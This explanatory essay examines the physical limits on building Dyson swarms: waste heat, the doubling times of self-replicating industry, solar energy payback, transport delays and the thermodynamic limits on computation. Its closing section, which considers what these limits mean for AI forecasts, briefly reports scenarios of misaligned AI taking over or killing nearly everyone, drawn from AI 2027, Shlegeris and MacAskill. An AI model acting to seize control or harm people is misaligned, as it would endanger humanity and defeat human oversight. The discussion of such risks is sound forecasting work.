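Direct heating from human energy use is still very small, at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from added greenhouse gases. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* examines when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C, and *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gives the answer as 67 years at 15% annual growth. AI's electricity use has been growing at about that rate, but the 67-year figure best fits growth that starts from humanity's entire energy use. Starting from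 AI's electricity use alone, it would take over a century. As the post notes, Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) also warns that heat from computing could use up Earth's small thermal margin. For a swarm builder, the heat limit is mainly a reason to move heavy industry off the planet early. If launchers put half their energy into lifting cargo and could release no more than 10¹⁶ watts of heat, launching a full swarm of 10 grams per square metre from Earth would take about 80,000 years. At that rate, they could launch a million tonnes of machinery, enough to start work on the Moon, Mercury or an asteroid, in about six seconds.

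## How fast self-replicating industry could grow

A million tonnes of machinery is 10⁹ kilograms, and a full swarm of heavy collectors needs about 10²³. Growing from one to the other means multiplying by 10¹⁴, and

log₂(10¹⁴) ≈ 46 doublings.

Construction time is roughly the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. An industry that doubles every month would need about four years, and one that doubles every year would need 46.

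The doubling time affects construction time far more than the starting or finishing mass does. If the doubling time is ten times longer than expected, the project takes ten times as long. Starting with 100 tonnes instead of a million adds only 13 doublings, and making the collectors 400 times lighter saves fewer than nine, although lighter collectors help much more with waste heat.

### Today's industry without workers

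Nobody has observed an industry that runs without people, so its doubling time has to be estimated from indirect evidence. In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion figures cover the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out.

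Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker and that industry reinvests everything it makes. Each product then has three possible uses: other industries can use it up, it can replace worn-out equipment, or it can become new equipment. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods used up per unit of output, D the replacements, K the stock of equipment that a unit of yearly output requires, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g. For a single industry the answer is simple. If its equipment costs as much as it produces in a year, after materials and repairs, g is 1 per year and the industry doubles in about eight months.

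| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as much as now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Plants running round the clock, cost of robots and computers included | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, plus costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Round the clock, no delays, no offices or services for human staff | 1.15 | 7 months |
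| The same, with all energy from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

At 1.15 a year, 46 doublings would take 28 years. With today's solar panels they would take 66.

Binder expects some further gains without new technology. When an economy doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years wastes material, so cheaper, short-lived equipment makes more sense. Old production methods also become attractive if robot workers cost very little. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel. With changes like these, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central range of 1 to 2 a year for the growth rate, or a doubling every four to eight months.

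Actual growth would start more slowly, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to expand at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double after full automation, and then about half as long to double again. People would also want to consume some of the output. If they reinvested only half of it, the doubling time would be 20 months, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

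Every process in the tables already runs at full scale somewhere. The estimates are good evidence that a shortage of workers, rather than of machines, keeps industry from doubling every year or two. But they assume full automation, which sceptics doubt. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum thought his work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. The tables also describe factories that have air, water, rich ores and roads. A builder on Mercury would have none of these and would need different factories, whose costs nobody has measured.

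### The fastest possible solar power

In the all-electric version of Binder's model, power generation limits growth. Today's solar industry would take 1.6 years to reproduce itself, while the machine-tool industry would take 29 days. Binder therefore asked how short the energy payback time could be if engineers designed a solar power system to multiply quickly instead of to last.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a material from raw minerals, about 7 megajoules per kilogram for iron and 29 for aluminium. The best modern plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. No future smelter will make aluminium with a hundredth of today's energy. Designers can save much more energy by using less material than by improving smelters.

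Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it over the ground and fix it down with steel staples, and it would last about a year. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. The panel and its staples have a mass of 100 grams per square metre. Each square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so the panel generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

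A useful power system also needs wiring, batteries and transmission lines. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of lines, the payback time rises to about 10 days, and the electrical equipment accounts for nearly two thirds of that. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce, the payback time would still be 3.4 days.

If all the power goes into building more of the system, the growth rate is one divided by the payback time. The doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week. That ignores the energy it takes to build the factories. Normally this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads its own cost over decades of production. In an industry that doubles every two weeks, however, the average machine is only about three weeks old. Binder's growth rate g therefore has to satisfy

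g(a + bg) = 1,

where a is 10.4 days, the payback time if factories were free, and b is 154 days squared, a measure of how much energy the factories take. The faster the industry grows, the younger its factories are and the more they add to the cost of each panel. The solution is 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days.

Allowing time to build factories and process materials raises this to 16 days. Binder also considered versions with and without batteries and long power lines. The shortest doubling time for each is between about ten days and a month, even if materials are delayed by up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain.

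These figures depend on generous assumptions about factories. Binder had the AI model Claude work out the lightest plant for each of 36 processes and how long it would take to build, so the plants are sketches that no engineer has tested. Most of them take two or three weeks to build, while Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest recent examples, took 168 days. Binder also checked the result against the amount of equipment that factories use today and got a doubling time of 32 days before delays. His main finding depends on building factories quickly, but not on making them very light.

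More importantly, this is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and other industries might grow more slowly. Making energy free in the 2017 tables raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit it. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics.

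In an earlier reply to a reader, djbinder doubted that chips would be the bottleneck, though he said he hadn't looked into it in detail. He argued that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that a builder can make up for slow production by starting more of them. This works for an industry that doubles every year, but it is much weaker for one that doubles every two weeks. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make. In that time the faster industry would double more than six times, so the chips it finished today would have been started when it was about an eightieth of its current size. If chips normally made up 1% of a factory's cost, they would slow growth almost as much as everything else combined.

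In space at Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight never stops, so each square metre of the same film would deliver about 340 watts without batteries and generate the energy used to make it in three or four hours. But much of the design depends on Earth. The plastic comes from oil or gas, and copper takes little energy to smelt partly because the sulphur in its ore burns in air. A builder on an airless planet would have no free oxygen and would also have to find carbon and hydrogen.

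### What months of travel do to growth

Payback times of hours or days are of little use if a new collector takes months to reach its orbit. In the Mercury plan, the five-year delay mattered far more than the energy supply. The delay equation for that plan, dA/dt = A(t − D) / p, applies to any swarm. If the collector area A grows in proportion to e^(gt), that factor cancels and leaves

g = e^(−gD) / p,

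where g is the growth rate, p the payback time and D the delay.

Without a delay, the growth rate is 1/p. If the delay is much longer than the payback time, the growth rate depends mainly on the delay and only logarithmically on the payback time. Solving the equation for several cases gives these doubling times.

| Delay | Payback 1 day | Payback 10 days | Payback 100 days | 46 doublings with 10-day payback |
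|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 hours | 7 days | 69 days | 10 months |
| 30 days | 8 days | 20 days | 88 days | 2.5 years |
| 200 days | 35 days | 63 days | 163 days | 8 years |
| 1 year | 57 days | 96 days | 220 days | 12 years |

With a delay of 200 days, cutting the payback time from ten days to one does not even halve the doubling time.

Delays of this length are normal for travel between orbits. On the lowest-energy path, cargo takes about 105 days between Mercury's distance from the Sun and Earth's, about 260 days from Earth to Mars, and almost a year from the middle of the asteroid belt to Mercury's distance. A swarm near Mercury's orbit that powered factories in the belt and waited for them to ship new collectors back would therefore double about every three months, even if each collector took only ten days to collect as much energy as was used to make it.

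The builder can shorten the trip by using more energy. At 100 kilometres per second, cargo covers the distance from Earth to the Sun in 17 days. Reaching that speed takes 5,000 megajoules per kilogram, over fifty times what the Mercury plan allows for lifting and processing. But for collectors of 10 grams per square metre, this is only 50 megajoules per square metre, which a working collector near Mercury's orbit would produce in under five hours. Slowing the cargo down on arrival might take about as much energy again. For heavier collectors, at 4 kilograms per square metre, reaching the same speed would add about 77 days to the payback time.

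Keeping most of the growth in one place would be simpler. If mines, factories and power plants multiply around a single body, and only the finished collectors travel, the trip adds to the construction time once instead of slowing every doubling. Forty-six doublings of 20 days each, followed by a year of travel, take about three and a half years. Waste heat limits how much industry one body can support, so the builder would probably have to spread out well before the last doubling.

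### Robots, rats and a factory on the Moon

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the first doublings of a robot workforce would each take about a year. US manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its equipment and buildings are worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this because AI could run factories day and night and manage them better. They also consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI management lowers it to about one.

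This agrees well with Binder's result, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting that they compare output with equipment, which is a simple version of Binder's own method.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to get faster because costs in many industries fall as total production rises. From data on this trend, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings until it reached two weeks, 46 doublings would take about seven years instead of 46. The first six would take more than four of those years. Davidson and Hadshar admit that they have no trustworthy cost data for robots, so they guessed the rate of acceleration from other industries.

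They use animals to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and can act on what they sense. But rats eat food that other organisms have made. Cyanobacteria are a fairer comparison with a solar-powered factory because they live on light, water, air and a few minerals. The fastest double in a couple of hours, but Binder notes that cyanobacteria can't generate electricity, move energy over long distances or build large rigid structures.

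Small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones. An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a normal-sized machine shop could reproduce itself in about a year. In a shop five times smaller, many processes run five times faster because parts and tools travel shorter distances. Shrinking the shop this much and running it around the clock cut the estimate to five weeks. Tiny machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. However, some processes, such as those in ovens and electric motors, don't speed up in the same way, and the shop has not been built.

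The best-known design for a self-copying factory off Earth comes from NASA's 1980 lunar study. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, where robots would mine the soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. Starting from 100 tonnes, reaching 10²³ kilograms would take 60 doublings, or about 60 years if the design never improved.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 46 doublings | Evidence |
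|---|---|---|---|
| The world's robots, most recently | 6 years | 276 years | Observed, with human workers, according to Forethought |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | 46 years | Design study |
| Automated US industry with present methods | 7 to 17 months | 28 to 66 years | Calculated from data on real factories |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | 5 years | Observed, with food supplied |
| Binder's minimal solar power system | 10 days to a month | 1 to 4 years | Calculated limit for energy supply only |

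### Smith's Mars swarm

Smith gives one of the few construction schedules for a partial swarm. Robots on Mars would use local rock to build satellites of about 290 kilograms, each with a folding mirror 20 metres wide. Electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit around Mars, where they would reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground. Smith calculates that 5.5 billion satellites could supply as much energy as humanity used in 2019, and that building them would take 47 years if 90% of the power went back into construction.

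Growing from one satellite to 5.5 billion takes 32 doublings, so each doubling takes about a year and a half. This is slow because Smith allows 10¹² joules for each satellite, including its share of the robots and other equipment. That is about 3,400 megajoules per kilogram, nearly forty times the Mercury plan's 90. At the efficiencies Smith uses, a satellite provides about 18 kilowatts of electricity on Mars, so it takes 1.8 years to supply the energy needed to make another. With the Mercury plan's figure, it would take 17 days.

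Smith says launch capacity limits the swarm's growth, and with only one launcher the swarm does not reach its target within 125 years. He then adds one launcher a year, each firing every five seconds, and reports that the swarm takes 47 years with 90% reinvestment, 60 with 70% and 83 with 50%. These times are almost exactly inversely proportional to the share reinvested, as they would be if energy were the only limit. Finishing in 47 years would require about 80 launches a second by the end, but 47 launchers could manage only about nine. With the launchers he describes, the swarm would not be complete until about year 58.

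The abstract also misleadingly gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output, which suggests that the swarm would capture around a hundredth of all sunlight. In the paper's calculation, the percentage is the share of the energy striking the mirrors that reaches users on Earth. About 15% of the sunlight striking the mirrors becomes electricity on Mars, and 5 to 19% of that electricity reaches users on Earth after two stages of wireless transmission. Multiplying these two percentages gives Smith's range.

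The power delivered to Earth, 18.35 trillion watts, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. The mirrors intercept about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output. Growing from there to a full swarm would take another 39 doublings, or 57 more years at Smith's rate. Smith's plan is for a very small partial swarm, so his 47 years and Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years are for different projects.

### How much of itself a factory can make

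Smith's plan also relies on Earth for scarce materials and some of the robots. Launch windows would open about every 2.1 years, and each trip would take seven months. A self-copying system's "closure" is the share of its own parts and materials that it can produce. NASA's 1980 team thought its lunar factory could reach 90 to 96% closure by mass. Earth would supply the remaining 4 to 10 tonnes for each copy, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as electronics, bearings and precision instruments.

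That would work well at first, since every tonne from Earth would produce 10 to 25 tonnes of factory. It can't continue for long, because imports would have to double as often as the factories do. If Earth could send a million tonnes a year for ten years, imports could make up only about one part in 40 billion of a swarm of 4.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, the light design at Mercury's distance. One gram of imported chips for each square kilometre of collector would add up to about 4,000 times the total Earth could send in that time. Long before the swarm was complete, the builder would need to make chips in space, along with the machines that make chips.

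Nothing built so far comes close to self-replicating industry. Hobbyists' 3D printers have been printing many of their own plastic parts since 2008, but people buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printers. A NASA experiment on Mars produced 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023, which shows that a machine can process local material there, though on a tiny scale.

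Robots have improved more quickly. Binder reported in August 2026 that AI-controlled machines could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models were operating robot arms and drones. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder argues that the mechanical parts have been good enough for decades, since industrial arms have long been more precise than human ones and people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. Robots lacked a cheap and competent controller, which AI may now provide.

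That is a good reason to expect much more automation in ordinary factories, where suppliers deliver finished parts. It is less relevant to closure, which also requires machines that can make those parts from rock. Binder himself writes that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not exist yet.

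## How much useful work a finished swarm could deliver

A builder who managed to make everything in space, including chips, could end up with a full swarm that catches nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. How much the builder could do with that power depends largely on the swarm's temperature.

### Why the energy has to leave again

A swarm can't keep storing sunlight for long. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, notes that chemical stores fill up at about one electronvolt per atom, which for carbon is 8 megajoules per kilogram. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector of 10 grams per square metre catches enough energy to fill a carbon store of its own mass in about a minute, and one of 4 kilograms per square metre does so in six and a half hours. Antimatter could hold far more, and Wright thinks a swarm might plausibly make it, but nobody knows how to make it efficiently. So unless the builder beams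 the power away, nearly all of it has to leave as heat, as fast as the sunlight arrives.

This balance fixes the temperature. A full swarm of radius R that radiates from its outside settles at the temperature T for which L = 4πR²σT⁴. The Sun's own surface obeys the same equation, with its own radius R☉ and temperature T☉, so dividing one by the other gives

T = T☉ √(R☉/R).

The Sun's surface is at 5,772 K, and Earth is 215 solar radii away, so a full swarm at that distance runs at 394 K. A panel in a sparse swarm would be cooler, at about 331 K, because it can radiate from both faces.

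The temperature in turn limits how much work the builder can get from the sunlight. Light brings in entropy, a measure of disorder, which nothing can destroy, so the swarm has to radiate it away. A joule of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. At 394 K it carries 14.7 times as much as a joule of sunlight, so about 7% of the power is enough to remove all the entropy that came in. The other 93% can do work before it too becomes heat. In general, the most work anyone can get is a fraction

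1 − T/T☉

of the sunlight. This is the Carnot limit, the same one that applies to steam engines.

Wright argues in his 2023 paper, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, that a swarm could in principle get close to this limit. An ordinary absorber wastes energy by radiating some of it back at the Sun. Optical circulators, which let light in through one port and send it out through another, could prevent this and pass the light through a long series of engines, each slightly cooler than the last. He presents the scheme as proof that physics allows such efficiency, not as a design. A simpler heat engine running at full power would reach about 74% efficiency at 394 K. The Mercury plan assumes one third, well below both that figure and the limit.

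### Larger and colder, or smaller and hotter

A sphere ten times as wide would run at 125 K and could turn 97.8% of the sunlight into work, a gain of less than five percentage points for a hundred times the area. At 10 grams per square metre, it would require most of Mercury's mass instead of a little more than the asteroid belt's.

Enlarging the swarm brings diminishing returns, because halving the share of sunlight that can't do work means halving the swarm's temperature, which takes sixteen times the area. In a 2020 review, Wright calculated that a sphere with Jupiter's mass at Earth's distance from the Sun would need to grow to more than twice the Sun's mass, at the same thickness, before 99% of the sunlight could do work.

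Making a swarm smaller and hotter lowers its maximum efficiency relatively little. A full swarm at 1,000 K has about a fortieth of the area of one at 394 K, and its limit is still 83%. Wright therefore expects a builder who is short of material to make the swarm small and hot. The argument is even stronger for a partial swarm, because halving the distance to the Sun quadruples the sunlight on each collector. The best place for the collectors would be as close to the Sun as they could survive.

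Swarms also don't have to be complete. Collectors on random orbits shade one another, and Wright finds that the best arrangement for a given total area has them overlapping a few deep. For engines, the best distance from the star is about 40% of the radius at which the same area would form a closed shell, and for computers it is about 70%.

### What solar cells would deliver

Real solar cells fall far short of the Carnot limit. Peters studied cells for his silicon swarm, which would cover 22% of a sphere beyond Earth's orbit. The cells would absorb part of the light and pass their heat to a black outer layer. The best material would have a band gap (the minimum energy a photon needs to free an electron) of about 1.3 electronvolts. According to pv magazine, such cells could convert at most 25% of the sunlight into electricity at Earth's distance from the Sun and about 400 K.

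His partial swarm delivers 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity, about 18% of the light it catches but still over 800 billion times human energy use in 2019. Raising cell efficiency from 25% to 93% would add less than two doublings to the swarm's output, so a builder who has already gone through dozens of doublings could accept inefficient cells.

The effect on Earth is a bigger problem. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but its warm panels would surround the planet and heat it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's estimate that this would warm Earth by 140 K. He thinks even his partial swarm, which would warm Earth by just under 3 K, would require some way of controlling the planet's temperature.

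In Balbi and Lingam's waste-heat formula, 3 K of warming corresponds to about 10 extra watts per square metre of Earth's surface. If Peters's panels radiated equally from both faces, they would send Earth about three times that amount. His design probably relies on the black outer layer to radiate most of the heat away from Earth.

Moving the swarm inside Earth's orbit, as in the Mercury plan, doesn't solve the problem. A full swarm there would block our sunlight and replace it with about the same power in infrared, which plants can't use. Collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun, but Earth would then receive the swarm's heat as well as normal sunlight, roughly doubling the power reaching it. Keeping Earth habitable would require aiming the radiators away from it or building only a partial swarm.

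### The limit on erasing bits

If the swarm runs computers, the useful measure is how many operations they perform, and temperature counts twice. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, so nobody can work out the inputs from the output. A colder computer can therefore do more with each joule, besides getting slightly more work out of the sunlight.

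At 394 K, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing 93% of the Sun's output by this gives 9.5 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second, in line with the 10⁴⁷ in Wright's review. His 2023 paper raises the result by a third, because thermal radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy per joule as conducted heat does. The table uses the corrected formula.

| Radius (Earth's distance = 1) | Area (Earth's distance = 1) | Temperature | Ceiling on work | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
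|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.024 | 1,000 K | 83% | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 0.15 | 633 K | 89% | 8 × 10⁴⁶ | 6.4 minutes |
| 1 | 1 | 394 K | 93% | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 125 K | 98% | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.8 hours |
| 100 | 10,000 | 39 K | 99% | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 28 hours |

Present computers are far from this limit. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), today's logic gates typically release about 100,000 times the minimum heat, so a swarm of similar hardware at Earth's distance would perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Running hardware more slowly doesn't always close the gap. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) measured the heat from erasing bits in a common type of computer memory and found that it stayed above Landauer's minimum even when the erasure took an effectively unlimited time.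 Other kinds of memory cell could do better.

### Would a Matrioshka brain help?

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, proposed a computer made of nested swarms, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. He thought that a single layer might use about 30% of the Sun's energy and several layers 80 to 90%. He meant the design to replace the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet, which he said would melt if it used a star's full output. A body of Jupiter's size would indeed have to be at about 18,000 K to radiate that much power.

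Wright's 2023 paper finds that nesting gains nothing for computers that reach Landauer's limit. The number of erasures by one layer at temperature T is proportional to

1/T − 1/T☉.

A hotter layer added inside the first, at temperature T₁, contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T☉. The outer layer then runs on heat at T₁ instead of sunlight, so it contributes only 1/T − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel when the two contributions are added, so the total is the same as for the outer layer alone. With less than perfect engines, an inner layer reduces the total.

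The result is different if each operation takes a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature, as it roughly does in computers far above Landauer's limit. The number of operations is then proportional to the total work, and the same energy can do work several times on its way out, like water passing through a series of mills. Adding a layer at 1,000 K inside a swarm at 394 K would raise the total work from 0.93 to 1.43 times the Sun's output while increasing the area by only a fortieth. Wright calculates that five layers between 1,000 K and 10 K could do work equal to 3.56 times the Sun's output, and an infinite number about 5.4 times.

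Bradbury's idea therefore suits inefficient computers better than ideal ones. Even so, the inner machinery would have to work at red heat, and the outer layers couldn't use silicon solar cells, because almost none of the infrared photons from a 1,000 K surface have enough energy to drive them.

### The case for very cold computers

Garrett, unlike Wright, expects a mature civilisation to spread its computers far from its star, where they would run at 5 to 28 K. Around the Sun, those temperatures occur at roughly 100 to 3,000 times Earth's distance. At 10 K, a joule can erase thirty times as many bits as at 300 K, and some superconductors work without refrigeration.

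The two agree on the physics but differ over what would be scarce. Garrett calculates that a swarm using all the Sun's light at 12 K would take about 0.4 Jupiter masses of film at 5 grams per square metre. This swarm would allow about 35 times as many erasures as a full swarm at Earth's distance, but the swarm at Earth's distance would need less than a millionth of Jupiter's mass in film of the same density. Garrett considers smaller cold swarms more realistic. One that used a ten-thousandth of the sunlight would need slightly more mass than his figure for the Kuiper belt, which is lower than Pitjeva's. But it would still need nearly 60 times as much film as the full swarm at Earth's distance, and would allow only about 1/300 as many erasures.

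Cold computing suits a builder who has plenty of matter and wants the most computation from a limited supply of energy over a very long time. Wright's small, hot swarm is much better for a builder who is still dismantling planets or asteroids, because that builder is short of matter rather than energy.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković extended the case for cold computing in 2016 by proposing that civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is colder. According to Garrett, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that the universe already contains vast reservoirs that could absorb the waste entropy, so computing now need not use more energy than computing later.

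### Computers that don't erase

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer uses logic whose inputs can always be recovered from its outputs, so in principle it could perform an operation without releasing heat.

*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) proves that a computer in thermal contact with its surroundings still produces entropy, and that in the best case the entropy per operation is proportional to the computer's speed. Halving the speed halves the heat from each operation and cuts the heat per second to a quarter. Four machines at half speed therefore give off as much heat as one at full speed, while doing twice as much computing. A swarm of reversible computers could keep increasing its output without catching more sunlight by adding machines and slowing them all down, but each doubling of output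 would take four times as many machines.

*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a solid ball of computers. Conventional computing grows as the square of the ball's radius, because the heat has to leave through the surface. Reversible computing grows as the radius to the power of 2.5. A ball ten times as wide could do 316 times as much reversible computing, but only 100 times as much conventional computing.

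Every real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing the record of what went wrong. Wright suggests that the limit of 10⁴⁷ per second would then apply to bits erased rather than operations performed. If the swarm had to erase one bit for every million operations, it could perform up to about 10⁵³ operations per second. This gain depends on reliable parts, however. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* describes circuits that work even if each gate fails once in 108 operations, but finds that the heat advantage disappears as the error rate approaches that level.

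### Signal delay

Better hardware cannot shorten the time light takes to cross the swarm. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a crossing takes 16 minutes and 38 seconds, so a signal to the far side and its reply take over half an hour. In a larger swarm, the delay grows in proportion to the radius, but the number of erasures grows only with the square root of the radius. Bradbury agreed that a bigger brain would think more slowly and that growth had diminishing returns. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, each layer orbits as close to the star as it can without melting, to keep the delays short.

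The signal delay across the swarm matters only for problems that need the whole swarm at once. A patch of collectors 1,000 kilometres on a side, at Earth's distance from the Sun, catches about 70 times as much power as humanity used in 2019, and light crosses it in about 3 milliseconds. The full swarm would contain about 280 billion such patches. It would work well on any task that splits into pieces small enough for one patch, but a calculation in which every step depended on results from the far side of the swarm could complete fewer than 90 steps a day.

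## What these limits imply for forecasts about advanced AI

Dyson swarms often come up in arguments about advanced AI, both as an example of what it might build and as a reason to dismiss the people who expect it. Critics rarely spell the dismissal out, but it amounts to this:

1. Forecasts of extremely powerful AI rely on megastructures such as Dyson spheres.
2. Physics rules out megastructures, however clever the builder is.
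3. The forecasts therefore fail.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but both are weak. Physics rules out a rigid shell made of atoms and a ringworld that depends on its own tension, but no known law forbids a swarm. Critics can still argue that a swarm would take thousands of years to build, but that depends on how heavy the collectors are and how fast machines can copy themselves. The premise that forecasts about advanced AI rely on such structures is weaker still, because most of the well-known ones don't need even a swarm.

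A casual promise of a Dyson sphere within two years is a fair reason to doubt a forecaster's judgement. A critic might argue that the forecaster has probably not thought about mining, transport or heat, and may have been just as careless about everything else. But someone who has never mentioned a Dyson sphere could make the same forecast about advanced AI for better reasons.

### What the forecasts need

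Ajeya Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI is a common example. The passage Epoch AI quotes doesn't mention Dyson swarms, which come from Epoch AI's own summary of what people in the field tend to claim.

Neither of Cotra's examples needs a swarm. Accelerating a 30-gram probe, the size Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in 15 minutes. Nobody knows how to build the launcher, but the obstacle isn't a shortage of sunlight. Cotra also wrote that AIs would develop these technologies, which could mean building a single working probe, whereas most of the work of building a swarm is making an enormous number of copies.

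Cotra gave more detail in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group that runs a podcast. She thinks that in the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at every task they can do remotely on a computer. Within a year or two of that, such AIs might control enough robots to run and repair chip factories and gather the raw materials, though she is very unsure how hard this will be.

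In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that a population of AIs that could survive and grow without humans is a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", and considers it plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes it might never happen. They discuss, among other things, tacit knowledge (know-how that workers have never written down) and the shortcomings of present humanoid robots.

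This debate matters more to AI forecasts than the one about Dyson spheres. A self-sufficient AI and a swarm both need machines that can make all their own parts, although on Earth the AI's machines would have air, water and existing factories to work with. Evidence that machines can't make all their own parts would count against both.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) do include a full swarm in their forecast, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note. They estimate how much "effective compute", a combined measure of computing power and software efficiency, could grow before reaching physical limits.

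| Source of growth | Room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 powers of ten |
| Better chips | About 6 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | About 9 more |

The estimate for chips powered from Earth comes from multiplying a possible hundredfold rise in AI's share of the world's electricity, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, by the roughly 3,000 times present energy use that solar panels on Earth could supply. Davidson and colleagues then assume that collecting the Sun's whole output would raise the energy supply another billionfold. Dividing solar luminosity by 3,000 times present energy use gives about seven billion, so their figure is slightly conservative. The 3,000 applies only to solar power, because waste heat from fusion plants would become dangerous at about 500 times present energy use.

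Without any power from space, the total falls from 33 powers of ten to 24. Better software accounts for more than half of those 24 and needs no new power plants. The software estimate is the least certain, since it depends on a comparison between AI training and human learning. Davidson and colleagues leave out human constraints such as regulation, and they say progress could slow long before reaching any of these limits.

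Other forecasts don't involve a swarm. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a "race" ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone, using biological weapons and drones according to the passage quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI will stop people from going about life normally within a year. A disaster within a year can't depend on a structure that would take decades to build.

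*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns of new weapons and of takeovers by AI or the people who control it. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects enormous benefits from AI but avoids "sci-fi" subjects such as space exploration because he thinks they make people take such claims less seriously.

Some disagreements among AI forecasters depend little on these limits. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly over whether AI that improves its own software will soon surpass every human expert, using roughly the computers that already exist. Erdil puts the chance of this before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Proof that Dyson swarms are impossible would not change either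 estimate much.

### A millionth of the Sun's output

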